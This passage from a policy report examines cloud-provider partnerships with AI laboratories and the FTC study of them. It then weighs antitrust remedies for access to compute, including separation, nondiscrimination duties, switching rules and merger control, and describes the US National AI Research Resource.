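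The laboratories also wanted customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run platforms where businesses can choose among many developers' models, and they already have relationships with thousands of those businesses. One of the companies said its partner laboratory intended to prioritize sales through such platforms over direct sales.

On this view, the deals made the market for models more competitive. OpenAI used about as much compute as Google DeepMind by the end of 2025, and it probably couldn't have done so without the backing of a very large cloud provider. A takeover would have left fewer independent laboratories. FTC staff had written in earlier guidance that a partnership can sometimes be preferable to a merger.

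However, the laboratories' need for capital and compute doesn't explain every clause in the contracts. A provider can rent out accelerators without demanding parity or a copy of the customer's technology. FTC staff noted that it was unclear whether the laboratories could have obtained capital and compute without accepting the other terms. If they could have, the companies' argument justifies the investments but not the restrictions.

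### Three concerns about competition

#### Access to compute and talent

A cloud provider that owns part of one laboratory has a reason to refuse compute to that laboratory's rivals. The strength of that reason depends largely on whether chips are scarce. When chips are plentiful, turning away a rival costs the provider the rental profit. If it owns a quarter of its partner, it receives only a quarter of any extra profit the partner makes as a result, so refusal is profitable only if the partner gains more than four dollars for every dollar of rental profit lost. During a shortage, another customer will take the machines at once, so refusing the rival costs the provider almost nothing.

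The study covered such a shortage. One provider wrote in 2023 that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs for short periods and couldn't commit to long contracts. In another document, which the FTC quoted, a provider's employee complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs, and that this was encouraging hoarding. These documents show that start-ups had trouble getting GPUs, but not that a provider turned away a laboratory to protect its partner. Staff didn't know whether the situation had improved since 2023.

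Exclusivity could also harm smaller cloud providers. A newcomer that can't sell to OpenAI or Anthropic loses some of the few customers large enough to support rapid growth. If it stays small, other laboratories have fewer suppliers to choose from.

Staff raised a similar concern about expert researchers, who are scarce too. They pointed to separate deals in 2024 in which Microsoft, Google and Amazon hired the heads of the start-ups Inflection, Character.AI and Adept, respectively. Staff considered it an open question whether the three partnerships would also concentrate talent.

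#### The cost of switching

A laboratory that wants to leave its cloud provider may face contractual and technical obstacles. In its 2023 deal with Amazon, Anthropic reportedly promised to spend $4 billion over five years, even if another provider made a better offer. A laboratory that leaves may also have to pay egress fees, which are charges for moving data out of the provider's cloud.

The technical work of switching clouds can be slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Custom chips make switching harder because each type needs its own software. At the time of the study, a laboratory could use Amazon's or Google's accelerators only through that company's cloud, so leaving the cloud meant rewriting code for different chips. Google has since begun selling its TPUs to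 other operators, which makes this less of an obstacle for laboratories that use them.

Despite these costs, Anthropic had agreements with both Amazon and Google, which gave it more bargaining power than OpenAI had while Microsoft was its exclusive provider.

#### Sensitive information

Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own models, so the partners whose plans and finances they learn about are also their competitors. One provider valued its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need. One company's document mentioned the risk of a cloud provider cloning its partner's research.

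The providers also learn from the platforms on which they sell models. Microsoft's catalogue had nearly 1,700 models in 2024. A provider can see which kinds are popular and develop its own versions, much as a supermarket can use sales of branded goods to plan its own-label range. This also affects laboratories that have no partnership with the provider.

The evidence for this concern is stronger than for the other two, at least about what the companies did. The documents show that sensitive information regularly reached at least one provider, and that at least one used comparisons of its own models with other developers' models when making business decisions. They don't show how much any provider gained from this, or whether any laboratory lost sales because of it.

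### The commissioners' disagreement

All five commissioners voted to let staff publish the report, but they disagreed about its conclusions. The chair, Lina Khan, said in the FTC's announcement that such partnerships can create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key inputs and reveal sensitive information.

Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing the contract terms but objected to the chapter on competition concerns, which he called speculation. The study was quick and covered only three partnerships, and staff had written that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond the study's scope. He advised readers to skip the chapter or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

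Ferguson still wanted the Commission to make sure that the large technology companies didn't gain control of AI innovators to protect their dominance. He thought AI might be the most significant challenge to that dominance yet. He was equally worried that hasty regulation would stifle the technology or drive it to hostile countries.

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, also rejected the chapter on competition. She and Ferguson joined each other's statements. She had no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI markets. She suggested that future research might examine whether contracts between these companies could lead to restrictions on free speech in consumer products.

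Ferguson's criticism is fair on access to compute, because staff described what a provider might do but had no example of a provider doing it to protect its partner. It is less persuasive on sensitive information, where the documents show what companies actually shared. His view became more important when he took over the agency. The FTC now lists him as chairman and Holyoak as a former commissioner.

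### Microsoft and OpenAI since the study

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement as OpenAI restructured its business. Microsoft then held roughly 27 percent of the company, a stake worth about $135 billion, according to PPC Land. Microsoft had held 32.5 percent before OpenAI's latest funding rounds.

Under the new terms, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had given it the first chance to supply any new compute OpenAI needed. OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI could now rent machines from any provider, but products it offered through an API would remain exclusive to Azure (Redmond Channel Partner, 2025).

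This restriction soon became a problem because OpenAI wanted to offer AI products on Amazon's cloud and Microsoft feared that this would break their contract, according to a report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. The companies announced another agreement on 27 April 2026. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud provider, although Microsoft says they will launch first on Azure unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but other companies can now license it too.

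Microsoft also no longer gives OpenAI 20 percent of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Previously, OpenAI could have stopped paying once it achieved artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The two companies no longer have to agree on whether that has happened.

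So the exclusivity that concerned FTC staff has largely gone. Even before the April agreement, OpenAI had deals with both Amazon's and Google's clouds (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). OpenAI reportedly wanted the change so it could reach more customers, though pressure from regulators may have helped bring it about. Press reports had already linked Microsoft's departure from OpenAI's board in 2024 to antitrust scrutiny. The FTC also has a wider investigation of Microsoft. Antitrust remedies could undo exclusivity terms without waiting for the companies to renegotiate.

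The financial ties, however, have grown. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its dealings with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including its share of OpenAI's revenue. That is far more than the $13.75 billion Microsoft had reportedly invested by late 2024. At the end of June, OpenAI had $6 billion in unpaid bills from Microsoft. Microsoft doesn't disclose its profit margin on this business, so outsiders can't calculate the real cost of its investment as in the circular-spending example.

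The old exclusivity clause no longer stops OpenAI from signing with other providers, but OpenAI has already committed much of its future budget to Microsoft. Its promise to spend $250 billion would be hard to escape, and at the 2026 rate of spending would take more than ten years to fulfill.

Microsoft depends on OpenAI, too. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports that Microsoft's filings suggest OpenAI accounts for around 70 percent of the company's AI revenue. Microsoft would therefore take a considerable risk by mistreating OpenAI. This gives OpenAI bargaining power that a start-up renting a few hundred GPUs doesn't have, so its success in loosening the contract may be a poor guide to what smaller laboratories can achieve.

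### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Amazon doubled its investment in Anthropic to $8 billion in November 2024, after the companies had finished sending documents to the FTC. Amazon became Anthropic's "primary training partner" as well as its primary cloud provider, and Anthropic agreed to train and run future models on Amazon's chips. The deal tied the two companies more closely through hardware, where switching is technically hardest.

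By contrast, the spending commitments that FTC staff listed are now small relative to Anthropic's budget. At the rate of spending that Josh You estimates for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would use up its original $4 billion commitment to Amazon in a little over a month, and its $3 billion commitment to Google even sooner. Commitments of this size can no longer do much to tie Anthropic to either provider, so its choice of chips and the terms of any newer contracts matter more.

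The partnerships have also begun to overlap. In March 2026 OpenAI completed a funding round of $122 billion, and Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights* lists Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft among the investors. Amazon has now invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. A provider that has invested in two rival laboratories has less reason to deny either one compute, but it also gains less when one takes customers from the other, and it may learn sensitive information about both. The FTC's study looked at three separate partnerships and didn't address this overlap.

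### Reviews by other authorities and the FTC's 2026 inquiry

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at the same three partnerships under merger law. In December 2023 it invited comments on Microsoft and OpenAI, a preliminary step before any formal investigation. It opened investigations of Amazon and Anthropic in August 2024 and of Google and Anthropic that October. According to the FTC staff report, the CMA had closed both investigations by January 2025, along with an inquiry into Microsoft's deal with Inflection.

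Merger law is poorly suited to these arrangements because it deals with one company gaining control or influence over another. A spending commitment or a parity clause can restrict a laboratory without giving the cloud provider any say in how the laboratory is run. The CMA's decisions to close the cases therefore do not settle whether particular contract terms harm competition. In January 2024, the European Commission considered whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI under EU merger rules, and the French competition authority began examining all three partnerships the following month.

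The FTC has since opened another inquiry into AI companies. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. That inquiry is about possible harm to consumers, not the laboratories' partnerships with cloud providers.

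## What antitrust remedies would change in the compute market

The FTC's study imposed no duties on anyone, so changing how companies sell or share compute would take a remedy, a rule or order that requires them to act differently. In AI Now's guide, Vipra and Myers West propose separating cloud businesses from both models and chip design, and separating chip businesses from the software that runs the chips. They also propose requiring owners of key infrastructure to serve everyone on equal terms, reviewing mergers earlier, and acting against unfair conduct. Finally, they would ban noncompete agreements, which stop employees from joining rivals, because engineers who can get the most out of limited hardware are hard to find.

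Von Thun and Hanley support most of the remedies on this list. They also want governments to cancel exclusive partnerships that unfairly limit competition and to make it easier for customers to change cloud providers. US agencies already have the legal power to impose some of these remedies, but others would need a new law.

| Remedy | Companies affected | What they would have to do | Main legal route in the US |
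|---|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | Cloud providers that develop models or design chips; Nvidia | Sell or spin off one of the businesses | A new statute, or a court order after a monopolization case |
| Nondiscrimination obligation | Cloud providers and Nvidia | Offer comparable customers the same prices, chips and delivery dates | A new statute, or a term in a settlement |
| Interoperability and switching rules | Cloud providers and chip designers | Publish interfaces and let customers leave cheaply | A new statute, or a narrower court order |
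| Merger control | Companies buying others, or stakes in them | Abandon, change or undo a harmful deal | Section 7 of the Clayton Act |
| Conduct case | One company at a time | Stop a particular practice | The Sherman Act or the FTC Act |

### Structural separation

In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway that owned coal mines could favour its own coal. A similar law for compute might bar large cloud providers from developing frontier models. Without one, a US agency that wanted to separate the two businesses would have to win a monopolization case and then persuade the judge to order a sale.

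Breaking up a company through antitrust litigation is slow and uncertain. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, but the company didn't give up its local telephone networks until 1984, under a settlement. A judge ordered the break-up of Microsoft in 2000, but an appeals court overturned the order a year later.

The Google search case shows how cautious enforcers are about AI. In August 2024, a judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The Justice Department then asked him to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, which opposed a forced sale. In March 2025 the department dropped the request, citing the risk of unintended consequences, and asked for advance notice of future AI investments instead. The judge's decision that September restricted Google's distribution contracts, including those for its Gemini chatbot, but did not require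 Google to sell its stake in Anthropic. Both sides appealed in early 2026. Cloud services were a side issue in this case, so it is weak evidence of how a judge would treat a complaint about compute.

#### If Google had to sell DeepMind

Suppose, for example, that a new law made Google sell DeepMind. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that DeepMind used about 1.6 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly a third.

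If Google had to sell DeepMind, hardly any accelerators would change hands at first. DeepMind's software runs on Google's TPUs, so the sale would have to include a supply contract lasting several years. Allocation would change once that contract ended and Google no longer had a reason to favour DeepMind over other customers. But Google also owns part of Anthropic, and keeping that stake would give it a reason to favour Anthropic over DeepMind. A separation rule therefore has to cover minority stakes as well as subsidiaries.

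The effect on prices depends on whether chips are scarce. If outside customers pay $2.50 an hour for an accelerator during a shortage, every hour that DeepMind uses already costs Google $2.50 in lost rent. After a sale, DeepMind would pay that rent itself, but it would have little reason to use less unless Google had been giving it more machines than their rental value justified, perhaps to keep them from rivals. If DeepMind then cut its use by a tenth, 160,000 H100-equivalents would come onto the market. That is less than 1 percent of the world's total, so rental prices would barely move, but it is about 13 percent of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

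When chips are plentiful, separation could waste some of them. Running an otherwise idle accelerator might cost Google only 30 cents an hour in electricity, and an in-house DeepMind could use it for any work worth more than that. An independent DeepMind would have to pay Google's rental price, so it might leave the machine idle. Economists call this double marginalization. Two companies each add a profit margin, so the final user buys less than a single company would have used.

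This is the main economic objection to separation, but contracts can solve much of the problem. For instance, DeepMind could pay a fixed annual fee and a low hourly charge, which would let it use spare machines cheaply. Economies of scale are a weaker objection. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that larger cloud providers have lower average costs, but selling DeepMind would leave Google's data centres under one owner. The loss of shared engineering is harder to judge. Anthropic helps Amazon develop chips without being part of Amazon, though Amazon is one of its largest investors.

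The number of accelerators worldwide would stay about the same for the first few years, since TSMC's advanced production lines are already full. If Google ordered fewer chips, another buyer would take the capacity. Over a longer period, separating Google's cloud business from DeepMind could affect investment. Suppose a machine costs $40,000, earns $35,000 in rent over its life after running costs, and adds $10,000 to the profits of the model business. Google would buy it while it owned DeepMind. A separate cloud company would buy it only if DeepMind promised at least another $5,000. DeepMind would gain from making that promise, and OpenAI's commitment to spend $250 billion on Azure shows that an independent laboratory can make very large commitments. A less established laboratory might struggle to convince its supplier that it could pay.

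The effect of separating DeepMind from Google would also depend on the new owner. Selling it to Microsoft would move the concentration there, and selling it to OpenAI would leave one fewer laboratory. Giving the shares to Google's existing shareholders would avoid both problems, but Google could still charge every laboratory a high price for compute. Separation would remove Google's motive to favour one laboratory but would not reduce its market power, which is why Vipra and Myers West also propose nondiscrimination obligations.

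#### Separating cloud services from chip design

The accelerators that Amazon and Google design can tie customers to their clouds, and Vipra and Myers West found that some AI companies had avoided the chips for this reason. A separation rule would make Amazon and Google sell their design businesses, and the new owners could supply every cloud provider.

The providers' own chips are the main competition for Nvidia, and a break-up could weaken it. A newly independent chip designer would lose its guaranteed customer and might also lose the money to keep up. Von Thun and Hanley wrote in 2024 that chips developed by the large technology companies were of little help to anyone else, but that is less true now that Google sells TPUs to other operators. Requiring providers to offer their chips to outsiders would preserve this benefit without a break-up.

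A rule written only for cloud providers would also miss chipmakers that expand into cloud services. Vipra and Myers West describe how Nvidia used the promise of H100s to get Microsoft, Google and Oracle to lease it servers in their own data centres. Nvidia then rented these servers to AI developers at a premium through its DGX Cloud service.

#### Separating Nvidia's chips from CUDA

CUDA is Nvidia's software for running general calculations on its GPUs. It includes a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chip, and libraries of ready-made routines. Many developers know CUDA well, and moving their programs to another company's chips takes extra work. Vipra and Myers West propose either separating the software from the hardware or requiring some interoperability, so that one company's products work with another's.

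Fully separating CUDA from Nvidia's chip business looks impractical. Nvidia gives CUDA away and earns its money from chips, so an independent CUDA company would have to start charging. It would also need Nvidia's confidential chip designs well before each launch. An interoperability order could instead make Nvidia publish technical specifications and drop any licence terms that make it harder to translate CUDA programs to run on other chips.

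A US case might rest on the law against tying, which limits when a seller can make customers take one product to get another. In 2001, the appeals court in the Microsoft case held that judges must weigh the benefits of bundling platform software before condemning it. Nvidia could argue that its chips work better because it designs the chips and software together.

Interoperability would mainly help smaller developers. The large laboratories can afford engineers to adapt their software, and several already use chips from more than one designer. Interoperability wouldn't quickly increase the supply of accelerators, because Nvidia's competitors also depend heavily on TSMC. It would more likely lower prices, since customers could more credibly threaten to buy elsewhere.

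### Nondiscrimination obligations

Unlike separation, a nondiscrimination obligation doesn't change who owns a business. US railways have had such duties since 1887, and telephone companies acquired similar ones later. Because the Supreme Court has made it hard to use antitrust law to force a company to deal with its rivals, a general duty for cloud providers would probably need an act of Congress. An agency could also negotiate a nondiscrimination duty in a settlement, but it would bind only the company that signed.

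Equal prices would achieve little on their own. If Google charged DeepMind and Anthropic the same $2.50 an hour, Anthropic would be paying another company, while DeepMind's payment would move from one Google account to another. Google could raise the price for both and lose nothing on DeepMind's share. The rule therefore has to cover how many accelerators each customer gets, how new they are, how fast the connections between them are and when they arrive, because Google can't offset these through its internal accounts.

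It also needs a fair way to ration. A provider might have 100,000 new accelerators and orders for 200,000, with its own laboratory and an independent one wanting 80,000 each and 400 start-ups wanting 100 each. If it gave everyone half of what they ordered, every customer would order twice as many as it needed next time. Serving customers in order of arrival would favour those who could commit years ahead, and an auction would favour the richest. A regulator would have to choose among these methods and then check the provider's records, including the orders of its own laboratory.

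Requiring chip suppliers to treat buyers equally can slow the spread of compute. Nvidia favoured small cloud companies such as CoreWeave during the 2023 shortage because it wanted more competition among its customers, according to Vipra and Myers West. Microsoft ended up renting GPUs from CoreWeave in a deal potentially worth billions of dollars. If a rule had required Nvidia to fill orders in proportion to their size, most of those chips would have gone to the hyperscalers. A rule meant to spread compute might therefore need to favour small buyers by reserving a share of chips for them.

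Vipra and Myers West would apply similar duties to marketplaces such as Amazon's Bedrock, where Amazon sells its own models alongside those of other developers. Fair treatment there would help those developers reach customers, but it wouldn't give them more compute for training.

#### The EU's Digital Markets Act

The European Union already has a law that could impose some of these duties, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). It regulates "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. In November 2025, the European Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as gatekeepers, and a third into whether the DMA could deal effectively with unfair practices in cloud computing (*Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025).

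The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) gives its preliminary view that both clouds should be gatekeepers under the DMA. Neither meets the numerical thresholds, but the Commission points to their size, their established customers and the cost of leaving them. It also thinks AI tools and partnerships have become a decisive factor when businesses choose a cloud, whereas the CMA concluded a year earlier that AI played a limited role in that choice. Demand for AI may have changed since then, but the CMA based its conclusion on evidence from customers and providers in 2025, and the Commission's view is still provisional.

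No final decision had come by the end of November 2026. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* cites two people who expected a decision within weeks. Amazon and Microsoft would then have six months to comply. Amazon responded that competition in Europe was healthy. Microsoft complained that regulators were ignoring the growing power of Google's cloud, which the two designation investigations don't cover.

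Designation as a gatekeeper would limit a cloud provider's ability to favour its own products and require it to support interoperability and let customers take their data elsewhere. But the DMA's explicit duty to offer business users fair and nondiscriminatory terms applies only to app stores, search engines and social networks, so a designated cloud provider might not have to share scarce accelerators fairly. The third investigation could lead to stronger rules. CNA's sources expected additional obligations for the two clouds but declined to describe them.

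The DMA has also complicated trade talks with the US, according to the Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*. The Commission has still used it to fine Apple €500 million, Meta €200 million and Google €890 million.

#### Sharing a fixed number of chips

Critics can fairly object that a nondiscrimination obligation does not increase the supply of chips. Any accelerator that goes to a start-up is taken from another customer, who might have used it better. Price controls would make the shortage worse if they discouraged new data centres.

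Supporters of the rule can reply that they want to change how compute is allocated. One percent of Google's compute is about 50,000 H100-equivalents, a small loss to Google and an enormous gain for a new laboratory. The case for taking these machines is strongest if Google favours its own laboratory over a customer who would pay more, because the rule would then move them to a more valuable use. If Google already rents to the highest bidder, supporters have to rely on the benefits of having more independent developers. The rule still wouldn't help a university that couldn't afford the going rate.

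### Interoperability and switching rules

A customer who can leave has some protection against a bad supplier, even without a nondiscrimination obligation. But the CMA found that less than 1 percent of UK cloud customers switch providers each year. Egress fees and differences between providers' systems discourage switching. The CMA also found that Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for years. UK businesses and public bodies spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and the CMA calculated that customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if a lack of competition raised prices by 5 percent.

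Under the EU's Data Act, cloud providers may currently charge departing customers no more than the cost of the move, and from 12 January 2027 they will be unable to charge for it at all, with limited cost-based exceptions, according to the law firm Kennedys. As Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts* explains, the Act covers foreign providers with customers in the EU, so it applies to American companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

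The Commission has proposed relaxing some of the Act's switching rules for custom-made services under older contracts. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, notes that this exemption would still phase out switching charges and wouldn't cover basic infrastructure, which includes rented accelerators. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* reports that the EU's member states were still negotiating the changes in July 2026.

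The US has no equivalent statute. A court can impose narrower duties after an antitrust case, as one did in 2002 when it required Microsoft to disclose how its servers communicated with Windows so that competitors' servers could do the same.

Free switching will matter much less to a frontier laboratory than to an ordinary business. At an illustrative fee of 5 cents a gigabyte, moving a petabyte of training data (a million gigabytes) costs $50,000. That equals two hours' rent for 10,000 accelerators at $2.50 an hour each. The laboratory's real obstacles are code written for particular chips and long-term spending commitments. During a shortage, other providers may also have no capacity to offer it. For a hospital that stores decades of scans and rents a few accelerators, however, fees for moving data could be a large part of the computing budget.

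#### What happened after the UK investigation

The panel that ran the CMA's investigation recommended using the UK's new digital markets powers against Amazon and Microsoft. These powers let the CMA give a company "strategic market status" and then impose duties written for that company. The panel considered this the only effective remedy that could address all the problems it found.

The CMA's board chose a softer approach. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), Amazon and Microsoft agreed to remove egress fees for UK customers who switch providers and to give them at least 180 days to move. They also agreed to lower the fees for customers who use several clouds at once, and to offer direct connections between their data centres and Google's. The lower fees could make it cheaper for a company to keep its data with Amazon while using Google's accelerators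 for AI.

Tech Policy Press points out that the commitments aren't binding, and the law firm Macfarlanes notes that the board didn't follow the panel's recommendation. The CMA reasoned that voluntary steps would help customers sooner and that it could still take formal action later. By October 2026 it could report some results. Society for Computers & Law's *CMA consults on designating Microsoft with SMS under DMCC Act* lists links between data centres, starting with Google's, and the complete removal of fees for customers changing providers.

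The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records that on 19 November 2026 it began collecting evidence about two technical obstacles: identity and access management, which controls who may use each service, and Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines. The CMA still has not given Amazon's or Microsoft's clouds strategic market status, but it is keeping a formal investigation under review.

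### Merger control

Section 7 of the Clayton Act lets US authorities challenge an acquisition that may substantially lessen competition. They can act before any harm occurs, while the companies are still separate.

Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm is the clearest case involving compute. Arm is a British company that licenses processor designs to much of the industry, including Nvidia's rivals. Nvidia announced the $40 billion deal in 2020, and the FTC sued to stop it in December 2021. As Vipra and Myers West explain, the FTC feared that Nvidia would restrict its competitors' access to Arm's technology and that Arm would stop developing AI functions that weren't tied to Nvidia's hardware. The companies abandoned the deal in February 2022, before any court had ruled, and Arm went public in 2023.

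Amazon, Google and Microsoft all use Arm designs in processors for their own data centres. If Nvidia had bought Arm, they would have depended on Nvidia for both their main GPUs and the designs behind these processors. Stopping the merger didn't create any accelerators, though, and nobody can know how Nvidia would have behaved as Arm's owner.

Merger control can't stop companies from growing by building their own capacity. Google didn't build up its stock of accelerators by buying other cloud providers, so blocking every future acquisition would not reduce that stock.

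US law is better suited to challenging investments in laboratories than the UK merger rules under which the CMA closed its inquiries. Section 7 covers purchases of part of a company's shares, even if the buyer gains no control, unless the buyer is a purely passive investor. It also sets no time limit for challenging old deals. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over a 23 percent stake in General Motors that it had bought around 1917. Du Pont was also a major supplier of paint and fabric to General Motors, and the Court found that the stake could unfairly protect these sales from competitors.

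The du Pont case closely resembles that of a cloud provider that owns part of a laboratory and sells it compute. In October 2025, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was slightly larger than du Pont's had been in General Motors. An agency could use the du Pont precedent to seek the kind of cancellation that von Thun and Hanley want. It would still have to show likely harm to competition, which is harder when OpenAI also buys compute from Microsoft's rivals. A forced sale might also leave the laboratory short of money, as Anthropic feared in the Google case.

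### Cases against particular conduct

An antitrust authority can target one harmful practice without reorganising a whole industry. Vipra and Myers West suggest cases against bundling chips with software and against restrictive licences. In the US, the Justice Department could bring such cases under the Sherman Act, and the FTC could bring them under the FTC Act's ban on unfair methods of competition.

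Microsoft's software licences are the most developed example. The CMA found that Amazon and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for software such as Windows Server than Microsoft charges customers on its own cloud. Amazon and Google pass on at least some of that expense, so the same software can cost more to run on their clouds. The CMA concluded that this weakens Microsoft's two most important competitors.

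Microsoft offered to lower egress fees but made no material progress on licensing, and the CMA opened a formal investigation of its business software in May 2026. On 16 October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip* reports that a final decision is due by February 2027 and that Microsoft disagrees with the CMA's view. If the decision goes against Microsoft, the CMA would still have to design and impose specific duties.

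The FTC's wider investigation of Microsoft, which became public in November 2024, also covers cloud computing and software licensing. US customers are impatient for a result. *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a survey in which technology leaders said they chose Azure mainly to avoid extra fees and called for regulators to step in. But customer complaints don't prove a violation. A US court might well treat a challenge to Microsoft's licence prices as a price-squeeze claim, a kind the Supreme Court rejected in 2009, so the FTC would probably need a different theory, such as tying.

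Winning a case against Microsoft over Windows Server licensing would do little for access to accelerators in the short term. Windows Server matters to companies running ordinary business software, while AI developers mostly train their models on Linux, a free operating system. Cheaper licences could help Amazon's and Google's clouds compete with Microsoft's, but these three companies are already the leading cloud providers.

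An advantage of conduct cases is that they test complaints one at a time, so unfounded ones can be rejected. The CMA found that the discounts providers offer in return for a promised level of spending don't currently harm competition, because rivals can profitably match them. It reached a similar conclusion about the free credits that cloud companies give to start-ups. A broad ban on such deals would have made compute more expensive for some of the customers it was meant to protect.

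#### Whether cases come too late

The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* ran from 5 October 2023 to 31 July 2025, and Amazon and Microsoft announced their voluntary steps eight months later. At the average growth rate of about 3.3 times a year, the world's stock of AI compute would have grown nearly 20-fold between the start of the investigation and those announcements. The US case against Google took almost five years from complaint to remedy. The industry can easily change before an authority finishes its work, as it did when Microsoft and OpenAI dropped their exclusivity terms without being ordered to.

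Fast growth also makes delay less harmful in one respect. If the stock of accelerators more than triples every year, about 70 percent of it is less than a year old at any time. A nondiscrimination obligation that arrived three years late would still cover nearly all the machines that mattered. It would do less to undo the ties customers had formed to one provider in the meantime, such as code written for its chips and decade-long spending commitments.

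Rules that apply in advance can spare regulators from proving harm case by case, but they aren't necessarily quick. The EU's Digital Markets Act became law in 2022, and four years later it still didn't cover any company's cloud services.

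## How the US National AI Research Resource works

A government can also supply compute itself instead of changing how companies sell theirs. The main US attempt is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which lets researchers and teachers apply for supercomputer time, cloud credits, models and data. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, has led it as a pilot since January 2024. The pilot has helped about 900 teams, but it has far too few machines to train a frontier model.

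### From a research cloud to an Operations Center

Stanford's AI institute, HAI, campaigned with 22 universities in 2020 for a shared research cloud, according to its report *National Research Cloud*. Congress agreed only to study the idea. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence act, required the National Science Foundation to set up a task force and plan a national resource.

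The NAIRR Task Force had 12 members, drawn equally from universities, government and private organisations. Its plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Most of this, $2.25 billion, would pay for computing, data, training and software. Congress would provide it in three rounds of $750 million, two years apart, so that some of the machines would always be new. An operating organisation would receive another $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluators $5 million a year. According to HPCwire, the task force estimated that every 1,000 users need about $53 million worth of advanced computing. At that rate, each round would serve around 14,000 users.

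The task force also suggested starting with a pilot, and President Biden ordered one in 2023. According to the NSF, the pilot had the backing of 14 federal agencies and 28 companies and nonprofits by September 2025. But *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (June 2025) noted that Congress had neither fully authorized nor fully funded the resource. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, but the NSF kept it going.

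Supporters in Congress have tried since July 2023 to make NAIRR permanent through the CREATE AI Act. Two House members reintroduced the bill in March 2025, and four senators from both parties reintroduced it in the Senate on 29 April 2026. The legislative database BillTrack50 lists the Senate bill's referral to the Commerce Committee that day as its latest action. The Senate bill would allow NAIRR to charge for access as long as it kept a free tier. Under the House bill, federal agencies and companies would donate the funding and Congress would appropriate nothing new, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*. The House bill would therefore protect NAIRR's legal existence but not guarantee it any accelerators.

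The NSF went ahead without a new law. On 1 September 2026 it announced the NAIRR Operations Center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The center will coordinate suppliers, train and support users, and build a national website for applications. It has a year to take over the pilot's website and to propose how it would handle allocations. For now, the pilot's teams still process requests.

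### What the money pays for

The center will receive $35 million over five years, according to the announcement of the winner, Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). That is about $7 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the task force wanted for the same job. The total matches NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), which offered one award of up to $35 million over up to five years. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* instead reported $35 million a year for up to five years.

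None of this money will buy compute for researchers. The NSF's terms bar the center from acquiring or operating the hardware that research projects use, and from choosing which suppliers to fund.

Money for machines comes through other awards. In July 2024, for example, the NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $5.3 million to add 34 servers with four H100s each to its Expanse supercomputer (Bruch 2024, *NSF Awards $5.3M Supplement to SDSC to Increase Expanse's AI Capabilities*). That comes to about $39,000 per H100, including the rest of the server. Many of the pilot's other machines come from older NSF programmes, so adding up the NAIRR awards would understate what the government has spent on its compute.

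| Funding | Amount | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Task force's request | $2.6 billion over six years | Compute, data, training and software |
| Operations Center | $35 million over five years | Staff, website, user support |
| Expanse upgrade | $5.3 million | 136 H100s and their servers |
| Integrated Data Systems and Services | $83 million | Data infrastructure |
| Regional AI hubs | About $100 million | Coordination and training |

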